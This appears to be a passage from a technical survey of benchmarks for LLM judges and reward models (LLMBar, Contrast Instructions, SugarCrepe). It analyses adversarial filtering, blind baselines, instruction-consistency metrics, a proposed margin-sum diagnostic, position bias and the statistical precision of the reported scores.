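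A low score on LLMBar doesn't show which feature misled the judge. Park and colleagues sorted the errors of six judge models on LLMBar and other tests into six biases. Besides length, these include preferences for specific details, such as figures and cited authorities, and for familiar knowledge. The preference for familiar knowledge could explain errors on the LLMBar item about the phrase "smaller fish to fry", where the wrong answer explains the common idiom "bigger fish to fry". A judge may choose that answer because the idiom is familiar, not because the text is better written.

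### Eight verdicts on each candidate

Zeng and colleagues used adversarial filtering to keep only difficult items. They took four ChatGPT-based judges from AlpacaFarm, an earlier project that simulated human feedback. Each judge compared the two answers once in each order, because judge models often favour an answer for its position. They removed an item if a majority of its eight verdicts agreed with the intended label.

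The filter removes any item on which at least five of the eight verdicts are correct, so every surviving item has at most four. The four filtering judges therefore average at most 50% on the surviving items before any manual edits, however good they are. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge in a note to their results that the filter makes the set harder for ChatGPT-based judges.

Filtering also lowers the scores of other models that make the same mistakes. Suppose three judges each get 70 of 100 candidate items right, and the filter removes every item judge A gets right. Judge B is related to A and shares 20 of A's 30 errors. Judge C's errors are independent of A's, so it shares about 9.

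| Judge | Score on all 100 candidates | Score on the 30 survivors |
|---|---|---|
| A, the filter | 70% | 0% |
| B, a relative of A | 70% | 33% |
| C, independent | 70% | 70% |

The three judges are equally accurate on the original items, but the filtered benchmark ranks C far above the others. LLMBar's filter is milder because it keeps items with up to four correct verdicts, but it skews the ranking in the same direction. ChatGPT's low score on the Neighbor subset (17.9% with a plain prompt) is partly due to the filter. LLaMA-2-70B-Chat scored almost as low, at 19.0%, although it was not used in the filtering. Either it shares many of ChatGPT's errors, or the polished wrong answers mislead both models even without a filter. Scores on the unfiltered candidates would help distinguish these explanations.

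Filtering also concentrates bad labels, because a competent judge often disagrees with a wrong label and the filter keeps items where the judge and label disagree. If 7 of 100 candidates are false negatives, and a judge is right on 80% of the sound items and at chance on the false negatives, then removing every item where it agrees with the label leaves about 19 sound items and 3 or 4 false negatives. The share of false negatives rises from 7% to about 16%.

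Something similar probably happened to the cube item. When the ChatGPT judges saw it, the answer marked as right was 144, and preferring a correct formula to a wrong number is defensible. The item passed the filter in that form and its answer was corrected to 96 afterwards, so the filter's results don't show that the finished item is difficult. Zeng and colleagues describe no second round of filtering after the manual edits.

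The manual review makes the filter usable. Zeng and colleagues examined every item and repaired or discarded those without an objectively better answer. Two co-authors who had not curated the items then judged a sample and agreed on 57 of 60 adversarial items. This is good evidence that the filter didn't merely collect errors, but it doesn't show that the benchmark is fair, since people can agree on every label in a set that still penalises one family of models.

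That objection is weaker for training data, where the aim is to correct a particular model's errors. Park and colleagues discarded every example that both of their filtering judges got right, as well as badly generated answers. These two steps removed about 60% of their data and left 8,504 examples.

### Wrong answers written by GPT-4

Zeng and colleagues built GPTOut, a 47-item subset of LLMBar, without neighbouring instructions. They asked GPT-4 for a response that resembles a correct one as closely as possible but doesn't help the user. GPT-4 usually failed, either by answering correctly or by being obviously unhelpful. They discarded one item in which GPT-4, asked to explain why 4/16 equals 1/4, wrote that the number 4 was playing hide and seek in the fraction.

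GPTOut isn't strictly contrastive, because its wrong answers aren't right for any other instruction. The label therefore depends entirely on someone's judgement that the answer is bad. In one published item, the user asks for a nickname. The right answer is a request for an interesting fact about the user, and the wrong one is "Nickname", which is a poor nickname but the only one either answer gives. In another, the user wants a sentence that reflects the order of the numbers 1 to 8. The supposedly wrong answer states that the sequence runs from the smallest number to the largest, which some readers would accept.

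Zeng and colleagues warn that GPT-4 may have an unfair advantage when judging wrong answers it wrote itself, since a model that can write a deliberately bad answer may also be able to recognise one. But GPT-4 could instead favour its own wrong answers, because earlier studies they cite found that judge models favour text from similar models.

The published scores show no clear advantage for GPT-4 on items it helped write. With the plain prompt, GPT-4 led Google's PaLM 2 by 13.8 points on GPTOut and by 13.1 points on Neighbor, where GPT-4 wrote nothing. However, GPTOut has only 47 items, so a moderate advantage could easily go unnoticed. The same concern applies to ChatGPT on the Neighbor items from ShareGPT, because ChatGPT wrote the wrong answers there.

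### Captions that models can judge without the image

Tests of vision-language models provide the clearest measurements of how wrong answers can be recognized from the text alone. Each test gives a model an image, the right caption and one or more hard negatives, which are captions that differ from the right one in a detail. The models are usually versions of CLIP, which scores how well an image and a text match. As with the cube, the wrong text is supposed to seem plausible until one checks it against the rest of the input.

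*SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examined three such benchmarks, CREPE, ARO and VL-CheckList. People wrote the correct captions, and programs made the wrong ones by replacing, swapping or shuffling words. The wrong captions included "The grass is eating the horse" and "Empty zebras", which anyone can reject without seeing the picture.

They tested this with two blind baselines, Vera (a model that estimates whether a statement is plausible) and a grammar checker. Each was given only the captions and chose the one it scored higher. The better of the two beat all 17 CLIP models in the comparison on nine of ten tasks. The table gives accuracy in per cent for five of them.

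| Task | Better blind baseline | Best CLIP model |
|---|---|---|
| CREPE, words swapped | 70.8 | 32.7 |
| CREPE, negation added | 66.2 | 31.3 |
| ARO, attributes swapped | 82.6 | 63.4 |
| ARO, word order shuffled | 74.3 | 44.9 |
| VL-CheckList, object replaced | 82.5 | 87.9 |

Clues like these can also make a model seem to improve more than it has. Hsieh and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP using captions with an added "no" or "not" as hard negatives. On new items of the same kind, it scored 99.5%, compared with 61.2% after ordinary fine-tuning. The gain was 0.3 points on wrong captions that mentioned an extra object or attribute, apparently because the model had learned to reject captions containing "no" or "not".

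To remove the clues, Hsieh and colleagues built a new benchmark in three stages.

1. ChatGPT rewrites each human caption into a wrong one by replacing, swapping or adding an object, attribute or relation. The prompt demands fluent sentences that make sense. Hsieh and colleagues left out negation, because the word "not" would always mark the wrong caption.
2. People compare the new captions with the images and remove false negatives. If the caption mentions a child on a sofa, for example, changing "child" to "girl" may leave it true.
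3. A program balances what remains. For each item, it computes by how much Vera prefers the right caption to the wrong one, and does the same for the grammar checker. These two gaps place the item on a square, which the program divides into 100 × 100 cells. For every cell, it finds the mirror-image cell, where both gaps are equally large but have the opposite sign, and it deletes items at random from the fuller cell until the two hold the same number.

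If the right caption scores higher by a certain amount in 30 items and the wrong one does so in only 12, the program keeps 12 of each. Deleting only the easy items would turn the clue into a sign of the opposite answer. Vera and the grammar checker score the captions without the image, so the items they get right have a usable clue in the text. LLMBar's ChatGPT judges, by contrast, were given the whole item, so they may have been right without relying on such a clue.

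The finished benchmark has 7,512 items in seven subsets. Vera scores between 49.2 and 49.6% on the subsets, and the grammar checker scores 50.0% on all of them, while people score between 97 and 100%. The program deletes items until these two blind models are at chance, so their scores show only that it worked.

### What the balancing missed

Two years later, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, tried blind baselines that Hsieh and colleagues had not used for balancing. Their simplest was LLaMA2-13B, a text-only language model, which chose the caption it considered more probable. For a caption of $l$ tokens $c_1, \ldots, c_l$, they computed

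$$L_{\text{total}} = \sum_{i=1}^{l} \log P(c_i \mid c_1, \ldots, c_{i-1}), \qquad L_{\text{average}} = \frac{L_{\text{total}}}{l}$$

where each term is the log-probability of a token given the tokens before it. Every term is negative, so extra words nearly always lower the total.

One SugarCrepe item adds a trash can to "A red fire hydrant on a city sidewalk". Suppose the original caption has 8 tokens with an average log-probability of −3, for a total of −24, and the addition has 4 tokens at −2 each. The longer caption then has a lower total (−32) but a higher average (−2.67), so scoring by total selects the original and scoring by average selects the longer one. When a wrong caption is the right one plus something extra, scoring by total tends to select the right caption because it is shorter.

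Udandarao and colleagues also trained a captioning model, BlindCap, on image–caption pairs from the web and fine-tuned it on captions from COCO, the source of SugarCrepe's correct captions. They tested it without images. All figures are accuracy in per cent, and chance is 50.

| SugarCrepe subset | CLIP, with image | LLaMA2, total | LLaMA2, average | BlindCap, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute added | 68.2 | 93.6 | 51.6 | 99.3 |
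| Object added | 77.2 | 92.0 | 16.3 | 97.8 |
| Attribute replaced | 80.0 | 59.0 | 55.3 | 74.0 |
| Relation replaced | 69.2 | 67.4 | 63.6 | 81.6 |
| Object replaced | 90.9 | 46.3 | 43.2 | 71.6 |
| Attributes swapped | 64.0 | 69.5 | 71.5 | 78.4 |
| Objects swapped | 61.4 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 74.4 |
| Mean of the subsets | 72.9 | 70.9 | 52.5 | 82.4 |

BlindCap's 9.5-point lead over CLIP comes largely from the two subsets with added words. On the other five, BlindCap averages 76.0% and CLIP 73.1%. But a score of 76% is possible without an image, which is still a serious defect in the benchmark. Fine-tuning on COCO raised BlindCap's mean from 79.0% to 82.4%, so the right captions seem to be recognizable partly by their COCO style. People wrote the right captions and ChatGPT wrote the wrong ones, and a language model can detect this difference, which Udandarao and colleagues call a distributional asymmetry.

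The balancing failed even against models closely related to those used for it. The grammar checker, a version of the small language model DistilBERT, averaged 52.7% in Udandarao and colleagues' test, while two other DistilBERT versions, trained on different data, averaged 67.8% and 68.5%. Flan-T5-XL, a larger text model, reached 79.5%. They conclude that filtering with one model is not a robust solution, because some other model will detect clues that the first did not.

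Hsieh and colleagues had allowed for this, writing that their two biases are interpretable by people and that other artifacts may remain. Their filter did remove the clues it targeted, and the older benchmarks had been far worse. A high blind score also doesn't prove that CLIP uses the clue. With the image, CLIP got 68.2% of the added-attribute items right, while a length rule would have scored above 90%. The blind score shows how well a model could do without the image, so a model has to beat it before its own score is evidence that it matches text to image.

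### Three checks for an instruction benchmark

In an instruction benchmark, the instruction corresponds to the image, so a blind baseline scores the answers without seeing the instruction. The main results for both Contrast Instructions and LLMBar compare models with random guessing and with people, but not with a blind baseline. Three scorers that need little compute would provide this missing comparison.

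To test whether the responses alone reveal the correct answer, one can give a judge model the two answers without the instruction, or train a small classifier on some items and test it on the rest. Contrast Instructions is protected against this shortcut if every pair is used in both directions, once under each instruction. A scorer that never sees the instruction gives each answer a fixed score $s(r)$. If $s(r^A) > s(r^B)$, it is right under instruction A and wrong under instruction B, and the reverse holds if $s(r^A) < s(r^B)$. Its accuracy is therefore exactly 50% unless there are ties. SugarCrepe deleted data to achieve this balance for two chosen models, whereas using each pair twice achieves it for every scorer that doesn't see the instruction.

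Each LLMBar item has a single instruction, so its two answers never swap roles and this protection is missing. In the Neighbor subset, where LLaMA-7B wrote the first version of the right answers, a classifier could learn to recognise that model's style. A blind score of 20% is as strong a sign of a shortcut as one of 80%. Reversing all of ChatGPT's verdicts on Neighbor would give a score of 82.1%, close to GPT-4's 85.4% with the best prompt. ChatGPT saw the instructions, so this isn't a blind baseline, but it shows how regularly something in these items points to the wrong answer. With 134 items, chance alone would put a blind score anywhere between about 41% and 59%.

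**A scorer that prefers longer answers** needs no model. Park and colleagues grouped LLMBar items by the length of the wrong answer relative to the right one, and found that their judge's accuracy fell markedly once the wrong answer was more than twice as long. In their own 80-item test, they kept the two answers' lengths within a factor of two, except in the items meant to test length bias.

**A scorer that counts shared words** uses the instruction only superficially, by choosing the answer that repeats more of the instruction's words. The table applies the length and overlap rules to five items that Zeng and colleagues print, with overlap counted in distinct words.

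| Item | Words in right answer | Words in wrong answer | Right answer's overlap | Wrong answer's overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube with side length 4 | 1 | 38 | 0 | 9 |
| "Smaller fish to fry" | 45 | 48 | 6 | 5 |
| Order of the numbers 1 to 8 | 16 | 19 | 10 | 3 |
| Make up a nickname | 24 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| What happened in Catalonia on 1 October 2017? | 5 | 80 | 0 | 6 |

Choosing the shorter answer is right in four of the five LLMBar examples. Choosing the answer that overlaps more with the instruction is right in two, wrong in two and undecided in one. This sample is tiny and comes from four subsets, but it suggests that the shorter answer is more often right in LLMBar. In the printed pairs from Contrast Instructions, the overlap rule picked the right answer five times out of six. Using a pair in both directions doesn't neutralise that rule, because the overlap changes with the instruction.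 LLMBar therefore needs a check for the length rule and Contrast Instructions needs one for the overlap rule, because these are the checks each seems more likely to fail.

When a check fails, the builder can balance the items as Hsieh and colleagues did, for example by keeping as many items with a longer right answer as with a shorter one. Udandarao and colleagues instead recommend removing the cause, by taking right and wrong texts from the same source and having models match several texts and images at once. In the cube example, one writer could answer both instructions briefly, with "96" for side length 4 and "6s²" for the general question. Each answer would be right for one instruction and wrong for the other, so favoring the longer or more polished answer would not help a judge. But the pair would no longer show whether a judge can resist an attractive wrong answer, which Zeng and colleagues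 set out to test.

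## Scoring a model on a pair of instructions

A mined pair with its answers attached gives a reward model four combinations to score, since each of the two answers can go with either instruction. Shen and colleagues compute two measures from these scores. For $N$ pairs, in which answer $r_i^A$ belongs to instruction $I_i^A$ and answer $r_i^B$ to $I_i^B$, response consistency is

$$C_{\text{res}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[R_\theta(I_i^A \circ r_i^A) > R_\theta(I_i^A \circ r_i^B)\big]$$

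and instruction consistency is

$$C_{\text{ins}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[R_\theta(I_i^A \circ r_i^A) > R_\theta(I_i^B \circ r_i^A)\big]$$

Suppose a reward model gives these scores:

| | "Random Access Memory" | "Read-Only Memory" |
|---|---|---|
| RAM question | 3 | 2 |
| ROM question | 4 | 6 |

Response consistency compares scores within a row. In the row for the RAM question (instruction A), the correct answer scores 3 and the other answer scores 2, so the model succeeds. Instruction consistency compares scores within a column. The model fails this test because "Random Access Memory" scores 3 under its own question but 4 under the other one.

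Both formulas count each pair in one direction only. If the ROM question had been instruction A, the model would have passed both tests, since 6 is greater than both 4 and 2. The result for instruction consistency therefore depends on the arbitrary choice of which question to label A. Counting both directions removes this dependence and gives the pair a response consistency of 100% and an instruction consistency of 50%.

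### A scorer that ignores the instruction

A scorer that ignores the instruction always ranks the two answers the same way, so, barring ties, it is right for one instruction and wrong for the other. Its response consistency is therefore exactly 50% when both directions are counted. It gets 0% on contrast consistency, which for a set of two counts a pair only if both comparisons are right.

Random guessing also gives a response consistency of about 50%, but it gets both comparisons right in 25% of pairs. The stricter count can therefore separate models that look the same on average, like these two invented ones:

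| | Both right | One right | Neither right | Response consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly ignores the instruction | 8% | 92% | 0% | 54% |
| Guesses each time, with 54% accuracy | 29% | 50% | 21% | 54% |

A reward model's scores could realistically depend very little on the instruction. In tests on mathematical reasoning, Xu and colleagues found that deleting the question generally changed the scores less than deleting parts of the solution did.

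A scorer that ignores the instruction always produces a tie on instruction consistency. The published formula requires a strictly higher score, so every tie fails and the scorer gets 0%. With half credit for ties, it would get 50%.

The 50% for response consistency holds only if each answer is right once and wrong once, which isn't true in LLMBar's Neighbor subset. If the wrong answer is the more polished one in 100 of the subset's 134 items, a scorer that always picks the more polished answer gets the other 34 right, or 25%.

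### What the ranking loss leaves open

The ranking loss ignores any shift in the scores, $c(I)$, that depends only on the instruction. If $R'(I \circ r) = R(I \circ r) + c(I)$, the shift cancels between the two responses in a preference record:

$$R'(I \circ r^+) - R'(I \circ r^-) = R(I \circ r^+) + c(I) - R(I \circ r^-) - c(I) = R(I \circ r^+) - R(I \circ r^-)$$

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train chatbots on preferences without a separate reward model, calls this a well-known under-specification of such preference models.

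In the example, subtracting 3 from both scores for the ROM question lowers them from 4 and 6 to 1 and 3. The gaps between the answers are still 1 and 2, and the pair's loss is unchanged. But "Random Access Memory" now scores 3 under its own question and 1 under the other, and "Read-Only Memory" scores 3 and 2, so instruction consistency rises from 50% to 100%, although the model ranks the answers to each question as before.

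Shen and colleagues expected reward models to do worse on instruction consistency for a related reason, which is that they are trained to rank responses and not instructions. In *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) draw a stronger conclusion from the algebra. They argue against ever comparing the scores of responses to different prompts, because a suitable choice of $c$ can reverse any such comparison.

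### When a failure on instruction consistency matters

Some uses of a reward model are unaffected by $c(I)$. Picking the best of several answers to one question is an obvious case. The ideal result of RLHF is another, as *Direct Preference Optimization* proves. Besides rewarding high scores, RLHF usually penalises the chatbot for moving away from its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best possible chatbot gives each response the probability

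$$\pi(r \mid I) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r \mid I)\, e^{R(I \circ r)/\beta}}{\sum_{r'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(r' \mid I)\, e^{R(I \circ r')/\beta}}$$

Adding $c(I)$ multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by $e^{c(I)/\beta}$, which cancels.

The term $c(I)$ can still affect training on the way to that optimum. PPO, a common optimiser for RLHF, compares each reward with a learned prediction of the reward for that instruction. If $c(I)$ adds 3 points and the prediction starts at the same value as before, every response to that instruction initially scores 3 points higher relative to the prediction. Wu and colleagues prove that PPO can therefore make different updates for two reward models with identical preferences, and see this as one source of PPO's instability.

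The scores also matter when developers filter a training set by keeping the highest-scoring responses across many instructions, so the failure on instruction consistency is a real fault for this use. With a cut-off of 3.5 in the example, developers would discard "Random Access Memory" as an answer to the RAM question (3 points) and keep it as an answer to the ROM question (4 points).

However, removing all differences in level between instructions would be a poor solution. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had reward models score four responses to each of 378 prompts and kept the highest-scoring 30%. People had rated the responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The selected responses had an average rating of 3.20 to 3.33, depending on the model, versus 2.83 for a random selection. The researchers then subtracted from each score the prompt's average score on twelve separately generated responses.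 This left the ranking within every prompt unchanged, but for the three models trained on pairwise preferences, the average rating of the selected responses fell by 0.15 to 0.33 points.

The part of the score that the ranking loss does not constrain therefore contained useful information, apparently about which prompts tended to get good responses. The same information can cause failures on instruction consistency. If the ROM question usually gets better answers, a reward model may score every answer to it higher, including the wrong answer "Random Access Memory". Low instruction consistency can come from this information about prompts as well as from confusion about which answer belongs to which question.

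### The margin sum

To separate these causes, one can add the two response margins, the amounts by which each instruction's own answer outscores the other answer:

$$M = \big[R(I^A \circ r^A) - R(I^A \circ r^B)\big] + \big[R(I^B \circ r^B) - R(I^B \circ r^A)\big]$$

Write each reward as $R(I \circ r) = a(I) + b(r) + g(I, r)$, where $a$ depends only on the instruction, $b$ depends only on the response, and $g$ covers everything that depends on their combination. Within each bracket, $a$ cancels because the instruction is the same. The first bracket contains $b(r^A) - b(r^B)$ and the second contains $b(r^B) - b(r^A)$, so $b$ cancels in the sum. What remains is

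$$M = g(I^A, r^A) + g(I^B, r^B) - g(I^A, r^B) - g(I^B, r^A)$$

A scorer has a margin sum of zero on every pair if it ignores the instruction or if it only adds a score for the instruction to a score for the response. In the example, the response margins are 1 and 2, so $M$ is 3. The instruction margins, which compare scores within a column, are −1 and 4 and also add up to 3.

The margin sum shows whether an instruction-only shift could explain a failure on instruction consistency. Such a shift raises one instruction margin by as much as it lowers the other. If $M$ is positive, some shift makes both comparisons correct. In the example, shifting the ROM question's scores by any amount between −4 and −1 does this, and the width of that range is $M$. If both instruction comparisons fail, $M$ is negative and no shift can correct both, because the reward model scores the wrong combinations higher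 in total.

This quantity has already appeared in print as a training objective. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *IOPO*, start from two instructions that differ in a few constraints and therefore need different responses. They add up the rewards of the two matching combinations, do the same for the two mismatched ones, and train a chatbot to maximise the probability $\sigma(M)$ that the matching group wins. There is no separate reward model, because the chatbot's own probabilities determine the reward:

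$$R(I \circ r) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(r \mid I)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r \mid I)} + \beta \log Z(I)$$

The term $Z(I)$ is a sum over all possible responses that can't be computed in practice, but it cancels in $M$ because it depends only on the instruction.

The margin sum is at most a small step beyond existing diagnostic tests. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski cite four papers, including *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, whose tests use gaps between rewards to detect mismatched prompts, and they note that these tests cancel shared shifts. *DynaCF* also measures a change in margin, but it keeps the prompt fixed and rewrites the preferred response in a plainer style, so it detects whether the model is sensitive to style, not whether it uses the instruction. Neither Shen and colleagues nor Zeng and colleagues report a margin sum for their pairs. A benchmark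 could report the share of pairs in which $M$ is positive. It could also report the average $M$, divided by the standard deviation of the model's scores because reward models use different scales.

The margin sum should supplement response consistency, because a model can use the instruction and still pick the wrong answer. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point to the bare answer "96" under both cube questions, and gives the long explanation 4 points under the question about side length 4 and 6 points under the general one. The margins are −3 and 5, so $M$ is 2. The model uses the instruction, but its bias toward long explanations is stronger, so it picks the wrong answer to the question about side length 4. The builders of a benchmark like Neighbor can use this calculation to tell such a model from one that ignores the instruction, provided they keep the retrieved instructions.

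Simple word matching can also produce a positive margin sum, because it depends on both the instruction and the response and so doesn't cancel. Scoring by the number of shared words gives an $M$ of 5 for the two EJ Manuel messages, 20 for the two news stories and 1 for the colour questions, even though word matching picks the wrong answer for additive colours.

The margin sum $M$ also depends on the scale of the scores. Suppose a grader's underlying scores for two answers are 4 and 5 under one instruction and 5 and 6 under the other. The second answer scores 1 point higher both times, so $M$ is zero. If the reported scores are capped at 5, the 6 becomes a 5 and $M$ falls to −1. The ranking loss gives differences between rewards a fixed meaning, as log-odds of a preference, so the margin sum suits reward models trained with that loss better than it suits judges that give marks out of five.

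### Judge models and the order of the answers

A judge model can do only the response comparison, and its verdict may depend on which response comes first in the prompt. Zeng and colleagues therefore run the judge on every item twice, swapping the order of the responses. They report average accuracy, which is the share of correct verdicts over both orders, and positional agreement, which is the share of items on which the judge picks the same response both times. The reward models they tested have no positional agreement score because they score each response separately.

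A judge that always picks the first response has an accuracy of 50% and an agreement of 0%, while random guessing gives about 50% for both. A judge that always picks the more polished response has perfect agreement, however often it is wrong.

Together, the two figures show how many items the judge gets right in both orders. If $s$ is the share of items with split verdicts and $b$ the share with two correct verdicts, then

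$$\text{Acc} = b + \frac{s}{2}, \qquad \text{Agr} = 1 - s, \qquad b = \text{Acc} - \frac{1 - \text{Agr}}{2}$$

With the plain prompt, GPT-4 had an accuracy of 64.2% and an agreement of 89.6% on the 134 Neighbor items. It was right in both answer orders on 79 items, wrong in both on 41, and right in only one on 14, so most of its errors did not come from the order of the answers.

Average accuracy alone can make one prompting method look better than another when the difference comes only from split items, where one of the two verdicts is correct. GPT-4 scored 82.5% when several copies with different roles discussed the answers, and 80.6% when it first wrote its own answer for reference. Both methods gave two correct verdicts on 101 items. The discussion method had 19 split items and the reference method had 14, and each split item earned half a point.

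Testing a judge on a mined pair in both directions takes four queries, one for each combination of instruction and answer order. Reversing the order tests for position bias, while changing the instruction tests whether the judge matches answers to instructions.

### How precise is a score on 134 items?

If a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ independent items right, an approximate 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on items of the same kind is

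$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 134 items with one verdict each, this gives:

| Items right | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | 25.4% | 18.0 to 32.7% |
| 67 | 50.0% | 41.5 to 58.5% |
| 86 | 64.2% | 56.1 to 72.3% |
| 114 | 85.1% | 79.0 to 91.1% |

Zeng and colleagues print no confidence intervals in their main tables. A judge tested in both orders gives 268 verdicts on the Neighbor items, two per item, but these aren't all independent because the two verdicts on an item usually agree. The interval should therefore be computed from item scores, with 1, ½ or 0 for two, one or no correct verdicts. The variance of these scores is $p(1-p) - s/4$, where $p$ is the mean score and $s$ is the share of items scoring ½. For GPT-4's 64.2%, this gives a 95% interval of 56.5 to 71.8%. Treating all 268 verdicts as independent would give 58.4 to 69.9%, which is too narrow.

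Comparing two models on the same items requires a different calculation, because only the items on which they differ affect the gap. Suppose one reward model is right on 12 items that another gets wrong, and wrong on 5 that the other gets right. The first leads by 7 items, or 5.2 points, with an interval of about −0.7 to 11.2 points, so the lead could be due to chance. Small effects take many more items to detect. With one verdict per item, distinguishing a score of 54% from 50% takes about 600 items.

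When many mined pairs come from one popular topic, a quirk in how the reward model scores that topic can affect all of them, so they can provide less information than the same number of independent pairs. A bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, should then draw whole groups of connected questions instead of single pairs. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski apply the same principle by resampling each prompt together with all its responses.

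## How reward models and judge models have scored

The first scores on Contrast Instructions and LLMBar date from 2023, and the models tested are long out of date. Reward models scored close to chance on Contrast Instructions, and several reward models and judge models scored far below chance on LLMBar's Neighbor subset.

### Chance-level scores on Contrast Instructions

Shen and colleagues trained reward models from LLaMA-7B on three of their datasets. For StackExchange, they used an existing reward model also based on LLaMA-7B. The table gives the results as percentages.

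| Dataset | Ordinary test | Response consistency | Instruction consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 67.3 | 50.1 | 48.2 |
| WMT | 78.0 | 56.4 | 48.4 |
| Twitter | 85.0 | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| RealSumm | 72.1 | 47.7 | 52.6 |
| Average | 75.6 | 53.6 | 49.4 |

All four reward models score well above chance on the ordinary test. On the mined pairs, only the Twitter and WMT models score noticeably above chance. With 1,000 pairs per dataset, guessing would usually score between 47% and 53%, so the StackExchange and RealSumm results could easily be due to chance.

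The RealSumm score is surprisingly low. In the printed pair of news stories, counting shared words is enough to pick the right summary both times. If the other RealSumm pairs are similar, the reward model did worse than counting shared words would. This may be because its training data compares summaries of the same story. Such summaries usually mention the same people, so a model can learn to rank them without checking whether the names match the story.

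The instruction consistency scores show that the reward models did not completely ignore the instruction. A model that did would get 0%, because the published formula counts ties as failures. The scores these models gave a response changed with the instruction, but were about as likely to be higher under the wrong instruction as under the right one. This is expected if changing the instruction mostly shifts the scores of all responses together, which the ranking loss allows.

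Training one reward model on all four datasets didn't help. It scored 53.0% on response consistency and 48.8% on instruction consistency. Shen and colleagues suggest that the tasks have too little in common for training on one to improve another.

They also trained reward models from three smaller language models.

| Language model | Parameters | Ordinary test | Response consistency | Instruction consistency |
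|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 72.4 | 51.8 | 51.2 |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 73.5 | 52.3 | 50.2 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 74.1 | 51.8 | 50.2 |
| LLaMA | 7 billion | 75.6 | 53.6 | 49.4 |

Accuracy on the ordinary test rises with model size, but GPT-J, which is four times as large as GPT-2, is no better on response consistency. LLaMA's lead over GPT-J comes from Twitter (6.6 points) and WMT (5.8 points), and it trails by 5.0 points on RealSumm. The models come from different families and were trained on different data, so these differences can't be attributed to size alone. The range of sizes is also narrow by later standards.

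### Below-chance scores on the Neighbor subset

Zeng and colleagues tested three models trained on preference data. Two are reward models from AlpacaFarm, one trained on preferences from people and the other on those from language models. The third, SteamSHP, reads both responses and picks one. The table compares the models' accuracy on the Neighbor subset and on LLMBar's Natural set, which has 100 items that Zeng and colleagues selected from existing preference datasets and corrected.

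| Model | Natural | Neighbor |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, preferences from people | 70.0 | 38.1 |
| SteamSHP | 63.5 | 23.1 |
| AlpacaFarm, preferences from language models | 68.0 | 17.9 |

The two AlpacaFarm models differ by 2 points on Natural and 20 on Neighbor. The adversarial filter may have caused part of the larger gap, because a reward model trained on language models' preferences could easily make the same mistakes as the filter's ChatGPT-based judges.

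Zeng and colleagues also tested five judge models, first with a plain prompt and then with their strongest combination of prompting methods. The table shows each judge's accuracy and the number of items, out of 134, that it got right in both answer orders. The counts are calculated from the published accuracy and positional agreement.

| Judge | Accuracy, plain prompt | Accuracy, combined prompt | Right in both orders, plain | Right in both orders, combined |
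|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64.2 | 85.4 | 79 | 111 |
| PaLM 2 | 51.1 | 69.8 | 49 | 75 |
| Falcon-180B-Chat | 44.4 | 51.5 | 20 | 14 |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 19.0 | 35.8 | 17 | 26 |
| ChatGPT | 17.9 | 38.1 | 6 | 23 |

Falcon's accuracy is close to 50% mainly because its verdict so often depends on the order of the answers, although it appears much better than ChatGPT. With the combined prompt, it picked the same answer in both orders on only 24 items. Compared with the plain prompt, its accuracy rose by 7 points, but the number of items it got right in both orders fell from 20 to 14.

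The source of the wrong answers explains most of the difference in scores between the two benchmarks. A preference for polished text roughly cancels out in Contrast Instructions but usually leads to an error in the Neighbor subset. The adversarial filter lowered the Neighbor scores further. On the Natural set, which didn't go through this filter, ChatGPT scored 79.0%.

GPT-4's results fit this explanation. The model scored 95.5% on Contrast Instructions when Shen and colleagues used it to check their labels, but only 64.2% on Neighbor with the plain prompt. The two tests used different items and prompts, so the gap does not measure the effect of polish alone.

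### Written rules and chain-of-thought prompting

Zeng and colleagues' simplest improvement was to add three rules to the prompt. The judge must put faithful execution of the instruction before helpfulness and detail, penalise answers that contain more or less than the instruction requires, and ignore the order of the answers. The other methods in this table use these rules and add a step.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 | LLaMA-2 | ChatGPT |
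|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 64.2 | 51.1 | 19.0 | 17.9 |
| Rules | 78.7 | 62.7 | 24.6 | 19.4 |
| Rules and chain of thought | 75.0 | 51.5 | 36.9 | 22.8 |
| Rules and the judge's own questions | 83.2 | 67.2 | 29.5 | 28.4 |
| Rules and the judge's own answer | 80.6 | 66.0 | 34.7 | 28.0 |
| Rules, own questions and own answer | 85.4 | 69.8 | 35.8 | 38.1 |

The rules alone raised GPT-4's accuracy by 14.5 points. They directly address the main difficulty of the Neighbor items. For example, the long explanation in the cube item breaks the rule that an output should contain neither more nor less than the instruction asks for.

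In chain-of-thought prompting, the judge writes a brief explanation before its verdict. Zeng and colleagues report this method only in combination with the rules, so their results don't show how much it would help on its own. Adding it to the rules lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 3.7 points. The number of items GPT-4 judged correctly in both orders fell from 101 to 94, and the number it judged incorrectly in both rose from 24 to 27. These small changes on 134 items could be due to chance, but they show no sign of a benefit.

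Zeng and colleagues attribute the poor result to the explanations, which often favoured the superficially better answer even more strongly. PaLM 2's larger drop seems to have a different cause. With chain of thought, the number of items it got right in both orders fell from 62 to 35, but the number it got wrong in both rose only from 28 to 31. On most of the lost items, it was now right in one order and wrong in the other, so the explanations made PaLM 2 more sensitive to the order of the answers.

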